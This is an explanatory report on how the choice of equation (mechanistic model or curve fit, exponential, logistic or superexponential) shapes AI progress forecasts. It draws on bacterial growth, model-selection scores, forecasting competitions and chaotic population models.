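# Choosing the curve for an AI forecast when theory and data fits disagree

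## What separates a mechanistic model from a curve fit?

In a mechanistic model, the equation follows from assumptions about what causes the outcome. In a curve fit, the forecaster chooses an equation because it matches past data, without making any claim about causes. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use both. One forecaster might draw a line through several years of test results and extend it to 2030. Another might write equations for how researchers, chips and AI assistants combine to produce progress, then calculate how much progress to expect by 2030. The two often agree about the past but can disagree widely about 2030, and much of that disagreement comes from the type of equation each chose.

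### Functional forms and fitting

A forecast's functional form is the type of equation it uses, without specific numbers. A straight line is a functional form, while "start at 3 and add 2 a year" is one particular line, with 3 and 2 as its parameters. In the table below, y is the outcome, t is time, x is some other input such as computing power, and the remaining letters are parameters. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced.

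| Form | Equation | On ordinary axes | With a logarithmic vertical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Straight line | A rising line bends over and flattens |
| Exponential | y = a · 2^(t/d) | Curves upward, ever steeper | Straight line |
| Superexponential (here a hyperbola) | y = a / (T − t) | Curves upward, vertical as t nears T | Still curves upward |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt)) | S-shape, flat near K | Nearly straight at first, then bends over to K |
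| Power law | y = a · x^b | Curve whose bend depends on b | Curve; straight if the horizontal axis is logarithmic too |

In the exponential, d is the doubling time, which is constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Each doubling in the hyperbola takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit before the date T, when the curve goes to infinity. Milder superexponential curves keep speeding up but never reach infinity. The logistic curve, or sigmoid, starts out almost exactly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, K. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If b is 0.5, for example, four times the input gives twice the output, whether the input goes from 1 to 4 or from a million to four million.

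Fitting a curve means choosing the parameters that bring it closest to the data, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps. For example, the University of Wisconsin's *Growth of E. coli Strain MG1655* lists hourly readings of optical density, a measure of cloudiness that rises with the mass of bacteria in a flask. In one run the density was 0.039 after two hours and 0.368 after six. That is 3.24 doublings in four hours, or one every 74 minutes. A proper fit would use all the readings, not just these two. Five growth curves gave doubling times from 63 to 74 minutes.

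The exponential gives a density of about 0.09 at three and a half hours. This lies between the readings at three and four hours, 0.071 and 0.131, and nearly any smooth curve through those readings would have given a similar value. Predicting inside the range of the data in this way is called interpolation, and predicting outside it is called extrapolation. Extrapolated to 24 hours, the same exponential gives a density of about 9,000, but the same strain stops growing at a density of about 7 even in a much richer broth than the one in that flask.

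### Bacteria in a dish

In *Escherichia coli Physiology in Luria-Bertani Broth*, Sezonov, Joseleau-Petit and D'Ari (2007) found that the bacteria double every 20 minutes in this common laboratory broth while food is plentiful. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, lists one to two billion cells per millilitre for a full culture in rich broth (*Stationary phase cell concentration at 37˚C*). Suppose a culture starts with one million cells per millilitre and has a ceiling of one billion. A forecaster who counts cells for the first hour and fits an exponential gets one million times 2^(t/20) cells per millilitre, with t in minutes.

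A second forecaster starts from the food. SOWISO's *Logistic growth*, a page from an online mathematics course, sets out the assumptions. The growth rate per bacterium depends on how much food is left, and in the simplest version it is proportional to it. Bacteria respond to a change in food without delay. Food disappears in proportion to the growth of the bacteria. Write N for the number of bacteria and S for the food:

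- Growth is dN/dt = cSN, where c is a constant.
- If one unit of food makes Y bacteria, then N + YS stays the same throughout. Its value, K, is the starting bacteria plus everything the starting food can be turned into.
- So the food left is S = (K − N)/Y. Substituting this gives dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), with r = cK/Y.

The solution is the logistic curve in the table. Pierre-François Verhulst first described it in 1838, according to *Basic Methods of Cell Cycle Analysis*. With the same starting count and the same early doubling time, the two forecasts run like this, in millions of cells per millilitre:

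| Hours | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 |
| 3 | 512 | 339 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 6 | 262,144 | 996 |

After an hour, the exponential and logistic forecasts differ by less than 1%, too little for an ordinary cell count to detect. After six hours, they differ by a factor of 263. The first forecaster could not have foreseen this from the first hour's data, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling is practically the same as an exponential.

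The second forecaster can restrict the shape of the curve. Even someone who knows only that the food is finite, and not how much there is, can rule out an exponential that runs forever. Such a belief, held before fitting, is a mechanistic prior. It rules out some curves but doesn't pick one. SOWISO calls the proportional link between food and growth a "special choice", and the French biologist Jacques Monod used a different one. *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures* (Monod, 1949) gives the growth rate as R·C/(C₁ + C), where C is the concentration of food, R is the maximum growth rate and C₁ is the concentration that gives half of it. If a culture starts with a food concentration of 100 times C₁ and uses up half the food, its growth rate falls by about 1%, whereas in the logistic model it falls by half. Finite food sets the same ceiling in both models, but Monod's culture grows at nearly full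 speed and then stops abruptly, so its curve is not a logistic. Monod noted that the slowing phase is often too brief to notice.

In real broth, however, Sezonov and colleagues saw steady growth end at a density of 0.3. The culture then grew another twentyfold at a falling rate, probably because the bacteria were using up one amino acid after another.

A mechanism can also have parameters that somebody can measure separately. This may be its most valuable feature for a forecaster, because early growth data cannot supply the ceiling. Monod reproduced measurements on purple bacteria that had acetate as their limiting food. Acetate at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 milligrams per millilitre produced 0.18, 0.36, 0.70 and 1.12 milligrams of bacteria, so each milligram of food made between 0.35 and 0.37 milligrams of bacteria. Someone adding 2.5 milligrams can therefore predict final growth of about 0.9 milligrams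 before any cells divide.

A mechanistic model can also predict what happens when conditions change. Sezonov and colleagues grew a culture until it stopped, filtered out the bacteria and put fresh ones into the used broth, where they did not grow. When the team added glucose, growth resumed, to a final density proportional to the glucose added. Alkalinity could also have explained this, because the used broth had become almost as alkaline as the species can tolerate, and growth on glucose makes it less so. The team therefore neutralised the broth without adding glucose, and the bacteria still did not grow. A fitted exponential could not have predicted any of these results because it has no variable for food.

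In the simple logistic mechanism, r = cK/Y, so doubling the food should double the ceiling and roughly double the early growth rate. The ceiling does double, but Monod found that the growth rate of *E. coli* levels off towards 1.35 divisions an hour as glucose rises. An experiment can therefore show that the mechanism is right about food running out but wrong about how food affects the speed of growth.

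Greulich (2023), in *Quantitative Modelling in Stem Cell Biology and Beyond*, argues that in biology a "black box" model fitted to data can predict very well, but only under the circumstances in which the data arose. A mechanistic model can handle new circumstances, but modellers can usually rely on one only when they have accurate measurements of most of its parameters. Without them, the model may still get qualitative behaviour right, such as whether a change is smooth or sudden, but rarely the numbers. This requirement matters a good deal for AI, where such measurements are scarce.

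### From picked curves to derived ones

An equation alone doesn't show whether a model is mechanistic or a curve fit. *Inferring multilayer interactome networks shaping phenotypic plasticity and evolution*, a study of microbial genetics, uses the logistic because it and two other S-shaped curves, the Gompertz and the Richards, give biologically similar results. This is a curve fit, and a reasonable one for comparing growth rates among strains. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* derives logistic growth from a mechanism that doesn't involve food, in which individuals meet in pairs and one dies, as might happen when they compete for space. A culture short of food and a culture short of space could follow the same S-shaped curve, but extra glucose would raise the ceiling only for the culture short of food.

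Modifying an equation can also strip it of its mechanism. In *New Insights into Modelling Bacterial Growth*, Powell, López and France (2020) describe how microbiologists altered the logistic and Gompertz equations, which have derivations, to fit the logarithm of population size. The altered versions still produce a good S-shaped curve, but Powell and colleagues regard them as mostly empirical descriptions whose parameters no longer have a straightforward mechanical meaning.

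Most mechanistic models have a derived structure that rests on at least one fitted relation. Even Monod's rate law, one of the most respected mechanistic models in microbiology, is partly a curve fit. Monod wrote that several different formulas would have fitted his measurements, and that he chose his because it was convenient and logical, being similar to a known law for enzymes. He also thought that hundreds or thousands of linked reactions set the growth rate, so the formula did not follow from enzyme theory.

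A model can also be deliberately part mechanistic and part curve fit. Herrgårdh, Madai and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid modelling for stroke care*, compare machine learning, which needs a lot of data but no knowledge of physiology, with mechanistic models, which need that knowledge but less data. They propose combining the two, because knowing how the body works leaves less to learn from the data.

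Models of AI progress tend to fall in the middle of this range. For example, the AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will take over AI research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version by a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This sort of model includes a causal mechanism, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research makes better AI. It also needs a number for the size of the speed-up, which is hard to measure. METR reports that many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long a task takes. When a parameter can't be measured, the modeller has to use judgement. A model with guessed parameters may still restrict the shape of the forecast, but it lacks much of what made the bacterial ceiling so useful, because that ceiling came from a yield measured in another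 flask.

### Explaining and predicting as different aims

Two statistics papers are the standard references on this subject, and both draw the line slightly differently from this report. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into "two cultures". The data-modelling culture assumes that some equation with random noise produced the data, estimates its parameters and checks the fit. The algorithmic culture treats the process as unknown, looks for any procedure that predicts well, and tests it on held-back data. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data-modelling culture and thought this was a serious mistake. He warned that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's.

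Leo Breiman's distinction between "data models" and algorithms differs from the one between mechanistic models and curve fits. Judea Pearl, known for his work on the mathematics of causation, recalled in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he had at first taken Breiman to be separating descriptive models from causal ones. But Breiman's data models include ordinary linear regression, which often has no account of causes behind it and is then a curve fit in the sense used here. His algorithms could also draw on theory. One of his successes was a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that detected chlorine in chemical compounds and was right 95% of the time. He had built its 1,500 candidate questions from research into the marks that chlorine leaves in the measurements.

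Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates the aims of modelling instead. Explanatory modelling uses data to test a causal theory. Predictive modelling uses data to predict new observations, by whatever method works. Researchers often assume that a model good at explaining must be good at predicting, and seldom check: Shmueli cites a survey of 1,072 articles in two leading journals on information systems, of which 52 made predictive claims and seven built or tested predictions properly. Her argument for keeping the aims apart rests on a standard decomposition of a forecast's expected squared error:

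expected error = noise + bias² + variance

A forecast's error comes from bias, variance and noise. Bias comes from using the wrong equation. Variance comes from estimating the parameters on a limited sample, since another sample would have given a different curve. Noise is what remains even with the right equation and perfect estimates. Someone explaining a trend tries to get rid of bias, but a forecaster cares about the total error. Even a forecaster who believes a mechanism may therefore predict better with an equation known to be wrong, if its parameters are easier to estimate.

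### What AI forecasters measure

AI forecasts plot a handful of quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Loss measures the model's prediction error, which training reduces. A language model's loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. The score cannot exceed 100%, so we know without any theory of AI that a rising line or exponential fitted to it must eventually fail.

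The time horizon is a newer metric. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3 (2025), it was around 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR estimates it from a logistic curve fitted to successes and failures, so the measurement already depends on a choice of functional form. A safety metric measures how often a system misbehaves or how often a safeguard holds, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the share of test tasks on which it cheats.

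## Can past data show which curve is right?

Past data can rule out curves that fit badly, but two curves that fit about equally well can still give very different forecasts, as the two bacterial curves did. For a logistic and an exponential, simple algebra gives the gap at every stage of growth.

### How far must a logistic climb before it looks different?

Take a logistic L that starts far below its ceiling K, and the exponential E that it resembles early on:

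- L = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt))
- E = (K/A) · e^(rt)

Since A·e^(−rt) equals K/E, the logistic is L = K/(1 + K/E) = KE/(K + E). Dividing by E gives K/(K + E), which is the same as

L/E = 1 − L/K

The logistic falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential. The two differ by a factor of 1.5 at a third of the ceiling, 2 at half, and 10 at 90%. A quantity that starts at 1% of its ceiling doubles more than five times before they differ by a factor of 1.5.

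Suppose each measurement is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, so a typical reading lies between two-thirds of the true value and 1.5 times that value. At a third of the ceiling, a reading below the exponential could reflect either slowing growth or measurement error.

Taking more readings helps less than one might hope, because the forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same readings. Suppose someone takes six readings, one per doubling time, while a logistic climbs from 1.5% of its ceiling to a third of it, and fits an exponential to their logarithms. Even if the readings are perfect, the fitted exponential misses none of them by more than about 8%, because its doubling time comes out 12% too long, which accounts for most of the slowdown. Six doubling times after the last reading, however, the fitted exponential is 15 times too high. If the readings have errors of a factor of 1.5,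 the forecaster would need roughly 240 independent readings over the same range for the misfit to reach two standard errors. Even 240 won't be enough if the readings share an error, for instance because they all come from one flawed set of test questions.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, attribute the problem to early data, which contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same problem in simulations, where data from the early and middle stages gave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. Some COVID-19 modellers suggested that logistic forecasts become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that those modellers had badly underestimated the ceilings, so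 they could not have known when they had passed a third. The rule could help only someone who knows the ceiling from another source.

All this assumes that the S-shaped curve is a logistic, whose growth rate falls a little from the start. Sandberg and colleagues also describe a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited, error-free data could not tell them apart. Monod's bacteria followed a similar pattern, growing at nearly full speed until their food was almost gone.

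Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Before the midpoint, estimates tend towards twice the current level, and the predicted turning point tends to fall close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect strong slowing from the outset.

They also tested whether outside knowledge helps. They drew five noisy points from the first half of a logistic with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method treated all ceilings from 0 to 2 as equally likely before seeing any data. The average of those is 1, so a forecaster who ignored the data would have got the right answer.

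### A slight bend in a straight line

The same problem arises when growth might be speeding up. On a logarithmic scale, a small quadratic term bends the straight line of an exponential:

log₂ y = a + bt + ct²

Suppose there are six years of data, with t counted in years from the middle of them, and c is 0.05. If growth averages one doubling a year, this bend means it speeds up from 0.7 doublings a year to 1.3 over the six years. The best straight line through the data differs from the bent curve by 0.05(t² − 3) doublings. Inside the data that is never more than a factor of 1.23, well within the measurement error assumed above. Beyond the data it looks like this:

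| Years after the last reading | Gap in doublings | Bent curve divided by straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 3.90 | 15 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 315 |

An equally slight downward bend puts the forecast below the straight line by the same factors, so six years out the upward-bending and downward-bending forecasts are more than 200 times apart. Reanalyses of METR's time-horizon data reach different conclusions about bends of this kind.

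A single exponent can do the same thing. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) uses a growth law from epidemiology, dC/dt = rC^p, where C is the number of cases so far. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and slower if p is less than 1. Epidemiologists use values up to 1, but values above 1 give superexponential growth, and p = 2 gives the hyperbola from the table of functional forms. If two curves start at C = 1, one with p = 0.95 and the other with p = 1.05, the growth rate falls by 21% in the first and rises by 26% in the second while C grows a hundredfold. Those changes would be easy to miss in noisy data. After 29 times the initial doubling time, the slower curve has reached about a million, an exponential has reached about 540 million, and the faster curve has gone to infinity.

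### Scoring the candidates

A flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as any simpler curve it includes as a special case. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) treats the exponential as a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential. A closer fit therefore doesn't show that the more flexible curve is right. Statisticians either penalize each extra parameter or test the curves on data they held back from the fitting.

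The figures below are invented. They are base-2 logarithms of some yearly measurement, so a rise of 1 means a doubling.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 11.7 |

The best straight line is −0.09 + 1.02t, and the best curve with a quadratic term is 0.31 + 0.78t + 0.022t². The line's typical miss is a factor of about 1.5. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are the most common penalised scores:

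- AIC = 2k − 2 ln(likelihood)
- BIC = k ln n − 2 ln(likelihood)

Here n is the number of readings, k is the number of parameters, and the likelihood is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. The calculation goes like this:

1. Add up the squared misses. They come to 3.722 for the line and 3.071 for the curve.
2. Turn these into likelihoods. If the errors follow a bell curve, −2 ln(likelihood) is n times the logarithm of the average squared miss, plus a constant that is the same for both models and can be dropped. This gives −14.05 for the line and −16.35 for the curve.
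3. Add the penalty. The size of the noise counts as a parameter, so k is 3 for the line and 4 for the curve. AIC adds 6 and 8. BIC adds 7.45 and 9.94, since ln 12 is 2.485.

The table gives the results, along with some other scores that the next paragraphs explain.

| Score (lower is better) | Straight line | Bent curve |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | −8.05 | −8.35 |
| BIC | −6.59 | −6.41 |
| AICc (AIC corrected for small samples) | −5.05 | −2.64 |
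| Leave-one-out error, in doublings | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hindcast error: fit years 0–7, predict 8–11 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Hindcast error: fit years 0–5, predict 6–11 | 1.53 | 2.96 |

AIC is slightly better for the curve, and BIC is slightly better for the line. Under the rule of thumb in *Multimodel Inference* (Burnham and Anderson, 2004), a model whose AIC is within 2 of the best has substantial support, one 4 to 7 behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 behind has essentially none. Neither model can be ruled out here, yet their forecasts for year 23, twelve years after the last reading, differ by a factor of 90.

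Burnham and Anderson also recommend the corrected version, AICc, when there are fewer than about 40 readings per parameter. It adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC, and here the correction changes the result to favor the line by 2.4. Most AI trends have too few readings per parameter to use plain AIC safely.

### What do AIC and BIC estimate?

AIC estimates how much information a fitted model loses, relative to the other candidates, when it is used in place of the real process. It is derived by considering how well a model fitted to one sample would predict another sample from the same distribution. For a yearly series fitted against time, the second sample would be the same twelve years measured again with new errors. AIC doesn't test predictions for year 23, so a model can describe years 0 to 11 better than the other candidates and still predict year 23 very badly.

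BIC instead approximates how probable the data were under each type of equation, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. If the line and the curve started out equally likely, the BIC scores above make the line 52% likely and the curve 48%. But a forecaster with a mechanistic prior might have given the curve only a 20% chance, for example because they knew of nothing that would make growth accelerate. They would now give it 19%. Nearly all of that figure comes from the prior, because the data hardly distinguish the two.

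The choice between AIC and BIC depends partly on whether the true equation is among the candidates. If it is, BIC will select it given enough data, as *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* explains, while AIC may keep selecting a more complicated one. *A Ranked Sparsity Extension to the Bayesian Information Criterion* says AIC is meant to get as close as possible to the predictions of the best model available, which makes sense even when every candidate is wrong. Burnham and Anderson prefer AIC because they think this is the normal situation outside textbooks. In that situation, with more data, BIC settles on the simplest of the candidates that come closest to the truth, which they call "quasi-true". They warn against mistaking this model for the truth, since a BIC probability near 100% only means that a model did better than the other candidates.

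For extrapolation, I suspect the dispute matters less than the literature on it would suggest.

Both scores assess a model over the range the data cover. If growth follows an S-curve and is still far below its ceiling, extra readings from the same years will provide more evidence about the curve's shape in those years but almost none about the ceiling. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth curves from the literature and tried to identify the right one on simulated data. Narrowing the choice to a class of curves was easier than finding the best single curve.

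### Testing on held-back data

Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one reading, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing reading, and repeats this for every reading. In the invented data, the typical error is almost the same for the line (0.67 doublings) and the curve (0.64). But ten of the twelve readings have neighbours on both sides, so the method mostly tests interpolation. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) makes the same objection to using it on time series.

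Leave-future-out validation respects the order of events. The forecaster fits the model to the data up to some date, predicts what came next, scores the prediction, then moves the date forward and repeats. This kind of test on past data is called a hindcast. *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) compares this method with leave-one-out validation on 98 yearly measurements of the water level of Lake Huron. The score is the sum of the log probabilities the model gave to the held-back levels, so higher is better. Leave-one-out gave −88.9, while predicting only one year ahead from earlier years alone gave −93.5. In the paper's simulations, too, leave-one-out made models look better at forecasting than they were, especially when the series had a trend.

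Hindcasts come closest to the forecaster's real task, but a short series gives unstable results. In the invented data, the curve does clearly better than the other model when the fit stops at year 7 and much worse when it stops at year 5. The fitted curve bends downwards with six readings and upwards with eight. Someone who can choose the cut-off date could therefore support either model.

The length of the data also limits what a hindcast can test. Testing a ten-year forecast takes at least ten years of outcomes on top of the years used for fitting, and a second test that overlaps the first adds little independent evidence. And people usually choose which equations to test after seeing the whole series, so the outcomes used to test a forecast have often already influenced that choice.

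### When the wrong curve forecasts better

The reversal between the two hindcasts is an example of the variance term in Shmueli's breakdown of forecast error. With twelve readings and errors of a factor of 1.5, uncertainty in the fitted parameters alone gives the forecast for year 23 a standard error of a factor of 1.8 for the straight line and a factor of 28 for the bent curve.

As a fairly exact rule, the quadratic term improves the forecast on average only if the true bend is larger than the standard error of its estimate. Leaving the term out causes bias and including it adds variance, and both grow with distance at the same rate, so the rule holds however far ahead the forecast goes. In this example, the break-even point is a growth rate that rises from about 0.82 to 1.18 doublings a year over the eleven years. If the true bend is gentler than that, the forecast is better on average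 without the term, even if the forecaster knows the bend exists.

Even when the straight line does better, its forecast can be far off. If the bend is right at the break-even point, the line's forecast for year 23 is wrong by a factor of about 26. The line may be the best single guess, but a range built around it will be far too narrow if it assumes growth is exactly exponential.

If a theory or a separate experiment supplies the size of the bend, the forecaster can include the bend without the extra variance of estimating it from twelve noisy readings. A good mechanistic model can help in the same way if its numbers are right.

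### Raw units or logarithms?

A fit also depends on how the forecaster measures error. For example, a forecaster might fit an exponential to four invented yearly values: 1, 2, 4 and 12. Minimising squared errors in the logarithms gives growth by a factor of 2.26 a year and a forecast of 122 three years after the last value. Minimising squared errors in the original units gives growth by a factor of 2.69 a year and a forecast of 232, nearly twice as high.

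In the original units, the largest values dominate the fit. The second fit comes within 1% of the 12 but misses the 1 by 39%, because that is a miss of only 0.39 units. On a log scale, a 10% miss counts the same at any size. Logarithms are the natural choice when errors are roughly proportional to the quantity measured, and the original units are better when errors stay about the same size. A forecaster who cares mainly about recent behaviour might still prefer the original units, but it is better to state openly that this gives recent data more weight. AIC scores from the two scales can't be compared without a correction.

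Sandberg and colleagues note that the type of noise matters for S-curves in particular. To detect a slowdown, forecasters divide the growth rate by the current level, and errors of a fixed size are more likely to distort that ratio than proportional errors are.

### Do simple methods beat complex ones?

Forecasting competitions offer a much larger test than any single series. The best known are the M competitions, named after the researcher Spyros Makridakis. Entrants forecast many series, and the organisers score them on outcomes they had not seen. The competition published in 1982 used 1,001 series, and the third, M3, used 3,003 series to test 24 methods.

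Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, calculated that simple methods had smaller percentage errors than complex ones in the early competitions, by 34% in the first, 27% in the second and barely 1% in M3. They think the gap shrank because entrants had learned from the earlier results and stopped submitting the complex methods that had failed worst.

Green and Armstrong's wider review found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. Simple methods were more accurate than complex ones, or about as accurate, in 84% of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong count a method as simple if the people using the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has, and they rated the methods themselves. They call their assessments crude and don't claim that the review is complete. Both had also argued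 for simple methods for years, which is a reason to treat the 27% as a rough figure.

The results of later competitions were mixed. In M4, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical methods, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. The winner mixed statistics with machine learning and was nearly 10% more accurate than a standard combination. All six pure machine-learning entries did poorly. Machine learning then won M5, in which 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that the winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best standard method. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, see this as a challenge to four decades of advice to keep methods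 simple, though they acknowledge that the result may not be repeated.

Only 48.4% of teams in the M5 competition beat a naive forecast, and only 7.5% beat the best standard method. If every team had submitted its best attempt, 12.2% would have beaten that method. Makridakis and colleagues attribute the difference to misleading validation scores, which led many teams to choose a worse model over a better one they already had. The teams were forecasting only four weeks ahead and had more than five years of daily data to test on. The ranking also depended on how error was measured. The winning methods did best on expensive and fast-selling products, which counted for more in the official score, while the team in eighth place was among the most accurate across the individual series.

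In the M6 competition, entrants forecast each month for a year how 100 shares and investment funds would rank against one another. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that 38 of the 163 teams that took part from the start beat a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability, and only three beat it in all twelve months.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to a forecast of AI in 2035. The monthly forecasts in the early competitions reached at most 18 months ahead, and University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* lists the organisers' conclusion that a method's accuracy depends on how far ahead it forecasts. The M5 teams could also learn from 42,840 related series, whereas someone forecasting AI has only a handful, all covering the same few years.

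These results also don't support extending an exponential for a decade just because it is simple. The simple methods that did well in the M competitions mostly forecast no change, or a recent trend that gradually flattens. Green and Armstrong recommend that kind of flattening when the trend is uncertain. An exponential with a constant growth rate is simple in their sense, but it is a much bolder forecast than those made by the simple methods that did well.

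Simple methods can also include a lot of knowledge about causes. Green and Armstrong cite work on American presidential elections that took the 27 causal variables used in nine published models and gave them all equal weight. The combined model's error was 29% lower than that of the most accurate of the nine. It relied on earlier research to decide which variables to include and in which direction each one pushed the vote, but it didn't estimate how much each one mattered, because there were too few past elections to do so.

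## Does knowing the true mechanism make a forecast more accurate?

Forecasting competitions can't show how much knowing the true mechanism improves a forecast, because nobody knows the true mechanism behind real data such as Walmart's sales. Researchers can test this in a simulation, where they write the equation, generate data from it, add measurement error, and see whether a forecaster who has the right equation beats one who has none.

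*Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data* (Perretti, Munch and Sugihara, 2013) tested this on animal populations. The mechanistic models forecast less accurately than the model-free methods, even though they were given the correct equation, an advantage ecologists don't have in the field.

### A population that never settles

The simplest population model in the test was the logistic map, a step-by-step relative of the logistic curve:

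next N = r · N · (1 − N/K)

N is the current population, K limits its size, and r is the factor by which a very small population multiplies in one step. If r is between 1 and 3, the population settles at a constant size. A little above 3 it swings in a regular cycle, and from about 3.57 it can become chaotic. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting point grows until two runs of the same equation have nothing to do with each other. Here are two populations that start 1% apart, with r = 3.7 and K = 1:

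| Step | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.851 | 0.921 | 0.735 | 0.746 | 0.775 |
| Starts at 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.861 | 0.913 | 0.663 | 0.532 | 0.268 |

Perretti and colleagues used these values of r and K. Their simulation changed the population at random by about half a percent at each step, and the readings had errors of about 20%. The forecaster fitted the model to 50 readings and tried to predict the next 50.

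To fit the correct equations, the team used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that mostly samples parameter values that fit the data well. The search often settled on values far from those used in the simulation, and the forecasts were poor. The most accurate short-term forecasts came from state-space reconstruction, which uses no population equation. It finds earlier stretches of the series that resemble the last few readings and predicts from what followed them. It was still the most accurate method when it had readings for only one of several interacting variables.

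### The right equation with the wrong parameters

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, repeated the logistic-map test on 50 simulated series and traced the failure to the fitting method. The standard method estimated r too low, in the range where the population settles at a constant value (0.66 at r = 2.9, for example). It then overestimated the measurement error to account for the fluctuating readings.

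A fit can prefer the wrong value because of how chaotic runs diverge. Suppose the population varies around its average with standard deviation σ. Someone who always predicts the average has a typical error of σ. Someone who runs the true equation from a slightly wrong starting point does better for a few steps. Eventually, though, that run has the same average and spread as the real population but no remaining connection to it. The variances of two unrelated quantities add up:

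expected squared error = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

The typical error is therefore √2 · σ, which is 41% larger than the error from predicting the average. Over 50 readings, a run with the true parameters diverges from the data. A stable r gives a nearly flat line through the middle of the data, which has a smaller error, so fitting selects the stable r.

Hartig and Dormann split the 50 readings into ten pieces of five, giving each piece its own starting population but using the same r and K for all ten. Five steps are too few for the runs to drift far apart, so the true parameters no longer fit poorly. Splitting the data this way nearly eliminated the bias in r. They took the idea from *On Statistical Methods of Parameter Estimation for Deterministically Chaotic Time-Series* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2003).

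Hartig and Dormann compared forecasts from the same equation using three sets of parameters: those from the standard fit, those from the split fit, and the true values that had generated the data. The standard fit forecast badly. The split fit did only a little worse than the true parameters, and its short-term errors were smaller than those Perretti and colleagues had published for their model-free methods. This is strong evidence that the original result came from bad parameter estimates, not a weakness in the equation. Hartig and Dormann also varied r from 3.2 to 3.9 and found that the bias in the standard fit appeared just as the population became chaotic.

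The rebuttal has some gaps. Hartig and Dormann didn't run the model-free methods themselves, and they tested only the simplest of the four population models, though they expected the others to behave the same way. Their forecasts also started from the true population. An ecologist would have to start from a reading that might be 20% off, which would shorten the range over which the equation is useful. Splitting the data gave them better estimates of the true mechanism, but they acknowledge that it isn't strictly correct, because each piece continues from the one before.

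Better estimates don't remove the long-range problem, since even the true parameters did worse than the biased, stable ones far enough ahead. But the long-range error is √2 times that of predicting the average only when the forecast is a single run. Averaging n runs that have drifted apart reduces the error to σ√(1 + 1/n), so with ten runs it is only 5% worse than predicting the average. The spread of the runs also gives a realistic range. A forecaster with the true equation can therefore match the average at long range but can't beat it, because the starting point no longer helps predict the population at a particular step.

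### When nobody has the true equation

In their published reply, Perretti and colleagues turned to what they call "the true model myth". A later contribution to the dispute, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, takes the phrase to mean the gap between the behavior of a real system and that of its model. A better method of fitting can recover the right parameters only if the equation has any. This is a fair point about ecology, but the title of the 2013 paper made a different claim, about the correct model.

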